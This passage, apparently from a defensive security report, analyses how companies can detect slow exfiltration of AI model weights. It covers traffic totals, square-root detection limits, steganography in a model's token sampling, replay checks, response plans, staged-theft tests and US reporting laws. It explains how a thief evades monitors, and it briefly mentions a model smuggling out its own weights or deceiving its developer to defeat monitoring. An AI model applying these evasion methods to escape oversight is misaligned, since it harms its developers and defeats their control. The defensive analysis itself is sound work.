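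A thief could also spread the data over many domains. Sending 0.7 bytes a second to each of 1,000 domains would move 60 MB a day, which is above the weights budget of 49 MB. A company can catch some of this by totaling traffic for each machine as well as each domain, since few machines need to contact hundreds of obscure domains.

The false-alarm rate matters as much when monitoring network traffic as when monitoring staff. If 0.004 is the share of legitimate domains that trigger an alert, a company whose machines contact 50,000 domains could get up to 200 false alarms. Most would come from the same few services, which the company could approve once. But a thief who took over an approved service would then go unnoticed.

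### When the logs expire first

These totals only work if the company keeps its records long enough. When Google searched Ding's history on 29 December 2023, almost eight months had passed since the last of the main uploads. With 90 days of logs, it would have found the 66 files from December but missed the thousand or more before them. Even with a year of logs, it would have missed everything from 2022, including the first 600 or so files.

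A running total that resets every month has the same problem, as it does in the loss budget for weights. The company should keep totals for as long as the files stay valuable, even if it deletes the detailed logs earlier. Storing ten daily counts for each of 5,000 staff, at 8 bytes per count, takes less than 150 MB a year.

To find out which files an employee took, the company also needs the detailed logs, or at least a list of document identifiers for people whose totals are unusually high.

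### Privacy

Keeping years of records on every employee is intrusive, and most have done nothing wrong. Work laptops can also hold personal material. Ding's notes app held a summary of a self-help book and advice to himself about getting on with colleagues, alongside the material about Google's chips.

The company can limit the intrusion on employees' privacy by counting documents without reading them, and by replacing names with codes until a person's total passes a set threshold. It could then require two people, one from outside the security team, to approve linking the code to a name. This would be slower, but an extra hour usually matters little when a theft has run for months.

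Some signals also produce more false alarms for certain groups. Google automatically limited network access for employees who travelled to China, North Korea and Iran. If trips to those countries also raised an employee's suspicion score, people with family there would trigger more false alarms. The Wire China notes that rights groups criticised an earlier series of mostly failed American prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. A company that uses travel records should compare false alarms across groups, and should use travel to interpret an unusual upload total rather than as a reason to open an investigation.

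## How small a leak can be and stay unseen

Every detector described so far misses leaks below some rate. Better records and tests can lower that rate, but some limits hold whatever tool the company uses. These limits depend mainly on how well the company knows its legitimate traffic and how closely the thief can imitate it.

### The square-root law

Suppose a company knows its innocent average exactly, and its observations vary independently with a standard deviation of *σ*. As with the running total described earlier, a thief who adds *δ* to each of *N* observations takes *N* × *δ*, while the noise in the total grows only to *σ* × √*N*. Staying within *z* standard deviations of the innocent total therefore limits the thief to:

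largest hidden total = *z* × *σ* × √*N*

largest leak per observation = *z* × *σ* / √*N*

With four times as many observations, the thief can hide only twice as much in total, so the leak per observation has to halve. In the earlier example, with a daily standard deviation of 10 GB and *z* = 3, the limit is 300 GB over 100 days and 600 GB over 400 days. A thief who took 3 GB a day for 400 days would have 1,200 GB, which is six standard deviations of the 400-day total.

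Measuring more often doesn't change the limit. Hourly totals give 24 times as many observations, but if the hours vary independently, each has a standard deviation of about 2 GB, and the limit for the whole day is the same as before.

The law describes how the total a thief can hide grows, but that total may already be too large on the first day. In this example, the thief could hide 30 GB that day. To keep the hidden total below the 36 GB loss budget for two years, the company would need to cut the daily standard deviation to about 0.44 GB.

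The formula also assumes that the thief knows when the company will stop counting. If the company never stops, it will eventually detect any constant leak, so the thief has to keep slowing down. Each day's evidence is proportional to the square of that day's leak. If the leak on day *n* falls as 1/√*n*, the evidence adds up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which has no upper limit. To stay hidden forever, the thief has to make the leak shrink slightly faster than 1/√*n*. But the sum grows so slowly that after ten years it is still less than nine times the first day's evidence.

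### The formal results

In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2007), Andrew Ker of Oxford University considered a criminal who hides data in some of the pictures on his computer. Investigators have a detector that estimates, with some error, how full of hidden data each picture is. They must combine the estimates into one decision about the whole collection.

Ker analysed three ways of combining a detector's estimates of how much data each picture hides: counting the estimates above zero, averaging them, and comparing how well guilt and innocence explain them. With all three, the amount of data the criminal could hide at a constant risk of detection grew with the square root of the number of pictures. The proof assumes that both sides know the number of pictures in advance, that every picture has the same capacity, and that the detector's errors are independent, centred on zero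 and unaffected by the amount of hidden data.

Averaging also requires extreme errors to be rare enough for the variance to be finite, and in Ker's own pictures they weren't. By his formula, the amount of data that can go undetected by averaging would then grow roughly as *N*^0.62, so 100 times as many pictures would hide about 17 times as much data instead of ten. With the other two methods, the amount would still grow as the square root of *N*. A company with occasional days of enormous traffic might have the same problem with simple totals.

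Ker tested the theory on 14,000 photographs. Detection was poor when 10 pictures were filled to an average of 1% of capacity, 100 to 0.3%, or 1,000 to 0.1%. From the first case to the last, the number of pictures rises 100-fold but the hidden total rises only tenfold, from a tenth of one picture's capacity to all of it, as the law predicts.

The criminal often did best by filling a few pictures completely instead of spreading the data thinly across many. This depends on the test, because one that counts nearly full pictures would expose him. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* extends the argument to the size of a single file, with experiments on three real hiding methods.

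Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a similar law for radio. A sender wants to reach a receiver without a listener noticing that she is transmitting at all. In *n* uses of the channel she can send a number of bits proportional to √*n*, while keeping

*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − *ε*

where *α* is the listener's chance of a false alarm, *β* is the chance of missing a real transmission, and *ε* is as small as the sender likes. If *ε* is 0.1 and the listener accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm, no test can have more than an 11% chance of detecting her.

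The result requires random noise on both links and a long enough secret shared in advance. It also assumes the sender knows a minimum for the listener's noise, and without that she has to send slightly less. If she tries to exceed the square-root limit, then as *n* grows, either the listener becomes certain to detect her or the receiver can't decode the message reliably. The listener can detect her just by measuring the total power received.

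Bash and colleagues explain that the laws for radio and for hidden messages both hold because the evidence from a small change is proportional to the square of its size. This reasoning doesn't apply if the leak changes nothing that a test can measure.

### Hiding without leaving a trace

If stolen data exactly reproduces innocent behaviour, more observations add no evidence, and the hidden total can grow in proportion to *N*. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) describes the square root law as a robust rule of thumb, but only for imperfect hiding. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the law "with a pinch of salt", because the models that allow faster growth differ mainly in which hiding methods they assume are realistic.

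Hiding data perfectly in photographs is probably unrealistic. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* points out that neither the person hiding data nor the person looking for it knows the source of innocent pictures perfectly. But a thief on a language model's inference server can read the exact probability of every possible next token. Encrypted data looks random, so the thief can use it in place of the random numbers that normally choose the tokens. The answers then follow the same probabilities as ordinary ones.

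The accomplice also needs those probabilities, at least approximately, to read the data. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the thief could steal a smaller model first and use its answers to send out the larger one, or distil a copy that matches the large model on a narrow set of prompts.

The full statement of Hopper, Langford and von Ahn's theorem, which came up earlier as a limit on text filters, shows how much a thief can hide this way. Take any filter that runs in a practical amount of time and wrongly flags a share *α* of innocent answers. Suppose also that a pseudorandom function exists, meaning a keyed formula whose output such filters can distinguish from true randomness with an advantage of at most *η*. Then there is a hiding method with these properties:

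- The filter flags its answers with probability at most *α* + *η*.
- The accomplice recovers the message with probability at least 1 − *ε*.
- The message can be as long as *H*_min − O(log(1/*ε*)) bits.

*H*_min, the min-entropy, is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely answer. If that answer has a one-in-a-million chance, the min-entropy is about 20 bits. A question with two equally likely one-word answers has only one bit of min-entropy. The last term is a small allowance for decoding errors.

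The theorem's method may be too slow to use, but Rinberg and colleagues report that practical methods for language models can hide almost as many bits as the text's entropy, its average unpredictability. No method that always decodes correctly can hide more bits than the entropy.

Replaying with a recorded seed narrows the innocent answers to the few that rounding errors could produce, but the theorem also applies to this smaller set. Rinberg and colleagues think a skilled thief who knows the seed could probably get close to their limit. Replay therefore slows the leak, but the total leaked still grows in proportion to the number of answers.

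In the experiments by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, rounding errors caused mismatches in 10% to 40% of the closest 2% of token choices, depending on the model. By a rough calculation, a thief who replaced these mismatches with ones that encode data, without changing the mismatch rate, could hide at most 0.009 to 0.019 bits per token in those positions, averaged over all tokens. At 250 billion tokens a day, that is 0.3 to 0.6 GB a day, enough to use up the 36 GB budget in two to four months.

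This estimate assumes that the thief controls every server and can copy the noise exactly. If the thief adds mismatches on top of the innocent ones, or copies the innocent ones only approximately, a test can accumulate the resulting difference, to which the square-root law applies. If the company makes its replays exact, there is no innocent noise to copy.

A company can also disrupt hidden messages without detecting them. *A square-root law for active wardens* (2011) considers a defender who adds noise to a hidden channel that has no secret key. The number of errors needed to break the channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the innocent material, so spreading the message over more text makes it less robust. The result doesn't apply to a thief and accomplice who agreed on a key beforehand.

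### When nobody knows what is normal

If the company's estimate of normal traffic could be wrong by *b* per observation, it has to allow for that error to avoid false alarms. A thief can then hide roughly:

*b* × *N* + *z* × *σ* × √*N*

The first term grows in proportion to *N*, which is why longer monitoring can't make up for a wrong baseline.

Ker encountered this problem with pictures. On his main collection, the detector's average error was only 0.00018 of a picture's capacity, but on other kinds, such as uncompressed colour pictures, it was often 0.005 or more. An error that size looks the same as someone filling 0.5% of every picture's capacity, and it causes many false alarms in the combined test when the collection is large.

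Calibrating the detector on pictures of the right kind removes the error, but the investigators may not know which kind they have. They could allow for the largest plausible error, but they would then miss any smaller leak. Or they could treat the average as unknown and look for pictures that differ from the rest. They would then catch a criminal who fills a few pictures with stolen data, but miss one who spreads it equally across all of them.

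A drifting baseline sets a limit of its own, because old observations become misleading. Suppose daily traffic has 10 GB of random noise and its underlying average also moves up or down by about 0.1 GB a day at random. The company looks for a jump by comparing the average of one period with that of the equally long period before it:

| Length of each period | Standard error of the comparison |
|---|---|
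| 30 days | 2.6 GB a day |
| 173 days | 1.5 GB a day |
| 1,000 days | 2.6 GB a day |

Measurements over short periods are too noisy, and the average drifts too much over long ones. Even with the best period length, a leak has to reach about 4.6 GB a day to stand out by three standard errors, and at that rate it uses up the 36 GB budget in eight days. Here the company would gain more from finding out why the average drifts than from collecting more data.

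### Failures that more data can't fix

A thief who controls the verification server and can make it approve everything can ignore all these limits. If there is a 5% chance of this, the company's chance of detecting the theft is at most 95%, however good its test is.

Two verifiers with independent 5% risks of failing would both fail only 0.25% of the time, but verifiers that share administrators or software are likely to fail together. If separate systems cost too much, Rinberg and colleagues suggest using code from before the intruder's known presence as the reference. The company would still have to work out when the intrusion began.

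Calibration has a similar weakness, because if a thief is already present, the thief's traffic becomes part of the baseline. Calibrating on more of the same traffic would only make the company more confident in a wrong baseline. Even a year of past traffic may not include a clean period, since some intrusions Mandiant investigated lasted more than a year.

An unmonitored route out can make limits on other routes irrelevant. If a forgotten backup connection can carry 100 GB a day, halving a leak of 0.6 GB a day through the model's answers barely reduces the total a thief could take.

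Some secrets are also too small for any of these limits to protect. A leak that would take 1,000 years to send out a terabyte would send out a 32-byte encryption key in about one second. In the experiments by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, the slowest attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B would have needed about 135 answers of average length to send such a key, and the test raised no alarm in 250 answers at that rate.

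### Whether time favours the defender or the thief

One common claim is that time favours the defender, because evidence accumulates and stolen weights become outdated. Another is that patience favours the thief, because a slow leak is harder to detect. Both follow from the same formula. If a thief takes *δ* a day for *N* days, or *T* in total, the accumulated evidence is:

*N* × *δ*² / (2*σ*²) = *T*² / (2*σ*²*N*)

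If the daily leak is fixed, the left side grows every day, which favours the defender. But someone stealing weights needs a fixed total, the size of the compressed file, so the right side shrinks as the theft takes longer, which favours a patient thief.

Compression reduces the time needed for a hidden theft by more than it reduces the file size. With 10 GB of daily noise, hiding a 1 TB theft within three standard deviations takes about 1,110 days, while hiding a compressed copy of 144 GB takes only 23. The time grows with the square of the file size, so making the file seven times smaller shortens the theft about 48-fold.

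But the thief may be discovered in other ways while waiting, such as through a tip or a routine inspection. The next table assumes a 0.6% daily chance of this, the rate implied by Mandiant's median for espionage. It also assumes that the thief wants the 144 GB copy and that the company checks the total once, on the last day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm.

| Length of the theft | Chance of passing the traffic test | Chance of avoiding other discovery | Chance of both |
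|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 3% | 93% | 3% |
| 30 days | 38% | 83% | 32% |
| 70 days | 73% | 66% | 48% |
| 200 days | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| 730 days | 96% | 1% | 1% |

The thief's chance of success rises as the theft is spread over more days, up to about 70, and then falls. If the test were the only way to discover the theft, and the weights kept their value, taking longer would always help. Reducing the daily noise from 10 GB to 2 GB would cut the thief's best chance of success from 48% to about 1%, because a theft slow enough to pass the test would take more than a year.

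Random checks also make waiting riskier. Rinberg and colleagues compare random replay to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can't tell when a guard is watching. They note that this deterrent fails if the thief can take everything in a single action.

A company loses the advantage of time if it deletes old totals or lets its baseline absorb the theft. A thief who imitates innocent behaviour perfectly can evade statistical detection even if the company avoids both mistakes. Going slower wouldn't make this thief any harder to detect statistically, and each extra day adds a risk of discovery by other means. The thief should therefore leak as fast as perfect imitation allows, so the company has to reduce how much someone can take while appearing innocent.

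### What would lower each limit

| Limit on what the company can detect | Cause | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden total that grows with √*N* | Random variation in innocent traffic | More exact records, and totals that never reset |
| A hidden total that grows with *N*, up to the unpredictability of the text | The thief copies the model's probabilities exactly | Recorded seeds that the thief can't choose, with replay |
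| A smaller total that also grows with *N* | The thief copies the innocent rounding errors | Exact replay on matching hardware and software, with the seed hidden from the inference server |
| A constant leak smaller than the error in the baseline | The company doesn't know the innocent average | Independent measurements on clean machines |
| A leak too small to separate from drift | The innocent average keeps moving | A documented cause for every change |
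| Any leak that the verifier approves | The thief controls the verifier | Separate verifiers that share no staff or software |
| Any leak already present during calibration | The company recorded theft as normal | Calibration on a clean, isolated machine |
| As much as an unmonitored exit can carry | The exit isn't in the ledger | Blocking by default, and regular searches for new exits |
| A key or password of a few dozen bytes | The secret is smaller than any measurable leak | Keeping it off exposed servers, and making it useless elsewhere |

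## Acting on an alarm and testing the system

A cumulative test can give strong evidence that something is wrong without identifying any transfer or answer that proves theft. The loss may continue while staff look for the cause. The company has to decide how much disruption the evidence justifies and how long it can investigate before it stops the leak.

### How much an alarm proves

In the replay test by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, the alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 200, meaning the mismatches are roughly 200 times as probable if the server's behaviour has changed as if it hasn't. If the company had put the chance of theft from that server at one in 1,000, the alarm would raise it to about one in six, assuming only theft could change the server's behaviour. The true figure is lower because a software fault can cause the same mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues recommend treating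 such signals as "probabilistic indicators rather than definitive evidence of compromise".

The company can start a second test on new traffic and replay more of it. Two alarms in a row are unlikely to happen by chance, whereas a theft or a fault will probably continue. If the company replays 500,000 answers a day instead of 50,000, the second test finishes in about a tenth of the time.

To distinguish theft from a fault, staff can send the same prompts to a freshly installed machine with identical hardware and software. If the mismatches appear there too, the software is the likely cause. If only the original machine produces them, it may have a hardware fault or an intruder.

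### How many days are left

The time available depends on the unspent part of the loss budget:

days left = unspent budget / suspected leak rate

Suppose a company has 600 GB left in a budget much larger than the 36 GB one in the earlier example. If it suspects a leak of 5 GB a day, it has 120 days before the budget runs out, or six days if the suspected leak is 100 GB a day.

Data that left before the alarm counts as lost. CUSUM can help estimate how much that was, because the last day its total was zero is a reasonable guess for when the theft began. For example, the CUSUM tuned to 3 GB a day subtracts 1.5 GB daily and raises an alarm at 193 GB. If its total was last zero 110 days before the alarm, the measured excess since then is 193 + (110 × 1.5) = 358 GB, or about 3.3 GB a day.

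That estimate is uncertain, because ordinary traffic over 110 days has a standard deviation of about 105 GB. A cautious company would add two standard deviations and assume a loss of 568 GB, or 5.2 GB a day. With a total budget of 1,000 GB, it would have 84 days left, compared with 197 on the central estimate.

### A response in steps

The company should start with steps that are easy to take and easy to reverse, and set a deadline for each of the others. The table uses the 600 GB example. The limits in the second column are illustrative, and the deadlines assume that the earlier steps haven't slowed the leak.

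| Step | Start when this much time is left | Leak of 5 GB a day | Leak of 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the logs and replay more answers | Any | At once | At once |
| Lower the limits on suspected machines and accounts | 180 days | At once | At once |
| Isolate the suspected machines, then replace their keys | 60 days | Day 60, with 300 GB left | At once |
| Question people who may be involved | 30 days | Day 90, with 150 GB left | At once |
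| Stop the service | 7 days | Day 113, with 35 GB left | At once |

The company should take every step sooner when the evidence is stronger. This timetable doesn't apply to stolen keys, because losing even one is unacceptable, so the company should replace a key as soon as it has good reason to think someone has copied it.

The company should save the logs first, because they may otherwise expire and saving them gives the thief little warning. Visible steps are riskier, since a thief who notices them may hurry. If the boundary lets an extra 150 GB out each day, someone who has been taking 5 GB a day could take the remaining 600 GB in four days. The company should remove that spare capacity before it does anything the thief might notice.

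Lower limits also give investigators more time. If the thief can't move to other machines, cutting the suspected machines' traffic by 90% should give investigators about 60 days instead of six. Rinberg and colleagues suggest limiting users or GPUs in proportion to the number of suspicious tokens they produce. They would combine user limits with identity checks so that customers can't avoid the limits by opening new accounts.

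A stricter option is to hold each answer until the verification server has checked it, and to generate a new one if the answer fails. Because replaying an answer is faster than writing it, checking everything from one server should take roughly a tenth to a third of another server's time. Customers would wait longer, and a thief who used only acceptable tokens would still pass the check.

Once the company has isolated a machine, Rinberg and colleagues advise examining its settings, code changes and access logs. The company should issue new keys only after isolating the machine, or an intruder may copy them too. If several separate systems raise alarms, investigators can compare the users, GPUs and software versions involved to find what the alarms have in common.

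Rinberg and colleagues would contact users who trigger an alarm and let them appeal, because unusual but honest work, such as creative writing, can look suspicious. When the suspect is an employee, investigators should search the old logs before the interview, which did not happen in the Linwei Ding case.

To protect customers' privacy, Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting each customer's suspicious tokens under a pseudonym that changes at regular intervals, and reviewing only pseudonyms whose counts exceed a limit. To catch a slow thief, the company would have to carry each total over to the customer's next pseudonym automatically, without revealing the customer's name.

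### Responding to suspected distillation

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI firms to secretly give distillers less useful answers, and firms can also apply this advice in steps. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers to suspected Chinese*, describes altering answers as a step for requests identified with high confidence as malicious.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes separate measures for suspected and confirmed distillers. One option for suspects is to switch them to a weaker model without telling them.

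The weaker model is useful when time is short. Suppose a linked group of accounts has collected 40,000 of the 50,000 useful examples in its budget and is collecting 30,000 a day. The provider has eight hours left, which may not be enough to confirm the links. Switching the group to the weaker model protects the stronger one while the provider investigates, and any innocent customers in the group still get answers.

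A secret switch prevents the appeals that Rinberg and colleagues recommend, so a provider could make the switch expire after a few days unless investigators find more evidence.

### Testing with harmless marked data

A detector that never raises an alarm may be broken, or there may have been no theft to detect. The company can find out by staging a theft of worthless data. The security team fills a file with random numbers, which resemble encrypted weights, and adds a secret mark so that the team can recognise every piece later. The team then sends the file slowly to an outside machine that the company owns. Two or three people know about the test and can stop it, while everyone else responds as they would to a real theft.

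The first step is to check that the meter counts the data. The team can do this quickly by sending 1 GB through an exit and looking for exactly that amount in the ledger. Testing the alarm takes much longer. A live test at 49 MB a day, the rate that uses up 36 GB in two years, could last as long as a real theft.

Instead of waiting for a slow live test to finish, the company can add simulated thefts to copies of old traffic records and run the detector on them. It can try many starting dates and leak rates, and record how long detection takes and how much is stolen by then. The results are only reliable if the old records contain no real theft and future traffic is similar. The company can check the simulation's predictions with a few live tests at faster leak rates.

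A few successful tests are weak evidence that a detector is reliable. If it catches ten staged thefts out of ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that it catches at least 95% of such thefts would take 59 independent tests without a miss.

Each exit needs its own tests. Suppose the company runs ten tests on each of five exits and detects every theft on four of them but none on the fifth. The overall detection rate is 80%, but a thief who finds the fifth exit can take data without setting off the alarm.

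To test whether it can detect leaks through the model's answers, the company can alter a known share of tokens on a machine that serves only its own test accounts, so no customer receives the altered text. It can then lower the leak rate until detection fails. If the detection test became unreliable below 0.03 bits per token, a thief leaking data at that rate could use up the 36 GB budget in about 38 days on a service sending 250 billion tokens a day. The company would then know it needed a better detection test or a lower cap.

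Data carrying the secret mark must still go through every check, because a thief could copy the mark. Staff should also remove test data from the records used to calculate normal traffic, or the test will make a real leak harder to detect.

A software update can open a new route out, change how the logs count data, or add numerical noise to the replay. The company should therefore repeat the quick meter test on every exit after each update, and repeat the simulations whenever innocent traffic changes noticeably. It should also disguise some of the staged thefts.

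Rinberg and colleagues also recommend scheduled red-team drills, in which staff play the attackers. The drills can test the response to an alarm as well as the detector. If staff take three days to isolate a machine after an alarm, a thief copying 100 GB a day gets another 300 GB, or half the budget in the earlier example. The times measured in drills should replace the illustrative limits in the response table.

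### When the company has to report the loss

American state laws on AI incidents exclude most thefts of weights. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The Assembly version of the bill amending New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same condition, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Someone could steal a complete model over two years, and the theft itself would not be reportable in either state unless someone was hurt.

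New York's original version was broader. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, its definition included compromised weights if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That could have covered a theft before anyone used the stolen model.

Reporting deadlines are hard to apply to a theft that happens gradually. New York's amending bill gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives California's deadline as 15 days from discovery. A bill analysis from the California Legislature counts the 15 days from the incident itself, so a slow theft might be overdue for reporting before anyone had noticed it.

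Suppose weights start leaking on day 1 and an alarm goes off on day 100. Investigators find altered code on day 150. On day 400 somebody uses the stolen model in an attack that injures people, and on day 430 the company learns that the attack used its model. The company had good reason to believe the weights had been stolen by day 150, but it had no reportable injury until day 400. The New York deadline appears to be day 433, and the California deadline day 445.

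Both states require a report within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Read literally, this requirement doesn't help the first victims of a stolen model, because the theft isn't a critical safety incident until it has hurt someone.

New York's report must also include the date of the incident. The bill doesn't specify whether this is the date of the first leak, the last leak or the injury. It also doesn't define "incident" or set a minimum for how much of the weights must be stolen, so 200 days of small leaks could count as one incident or thousands.

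The number of incidents could matter under another part of the definition, which covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", because one threshold is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss from a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count. The harm must come from a model helping to create certain weapons, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A person copying weights doesn't meet this condition, but a model that smuggled out its own weights might. New York separately covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, even when nobody is hurt, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

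The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even without an injury. It asks companies to send a first report within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved. A company whose evidence grew over months would still have to decide which day it became aware.

The penalties are small for a large developer. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York exempts the reports from its public-records law, so a company can file one without alerting the thief.

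A company can settle some of these questions before an alarm. It can decide what evidence counts as reasonable belief, such as a second alarm, on new traffic, that a software fault doesn't explain. It should record the estimated start of the leak, each alarm, the confirmation and any known injury as separate dates. New York's bill also requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If a company includes its reporting rule and its schedule of leak tests in what it publishes, the state can fine it for failing to follow them.
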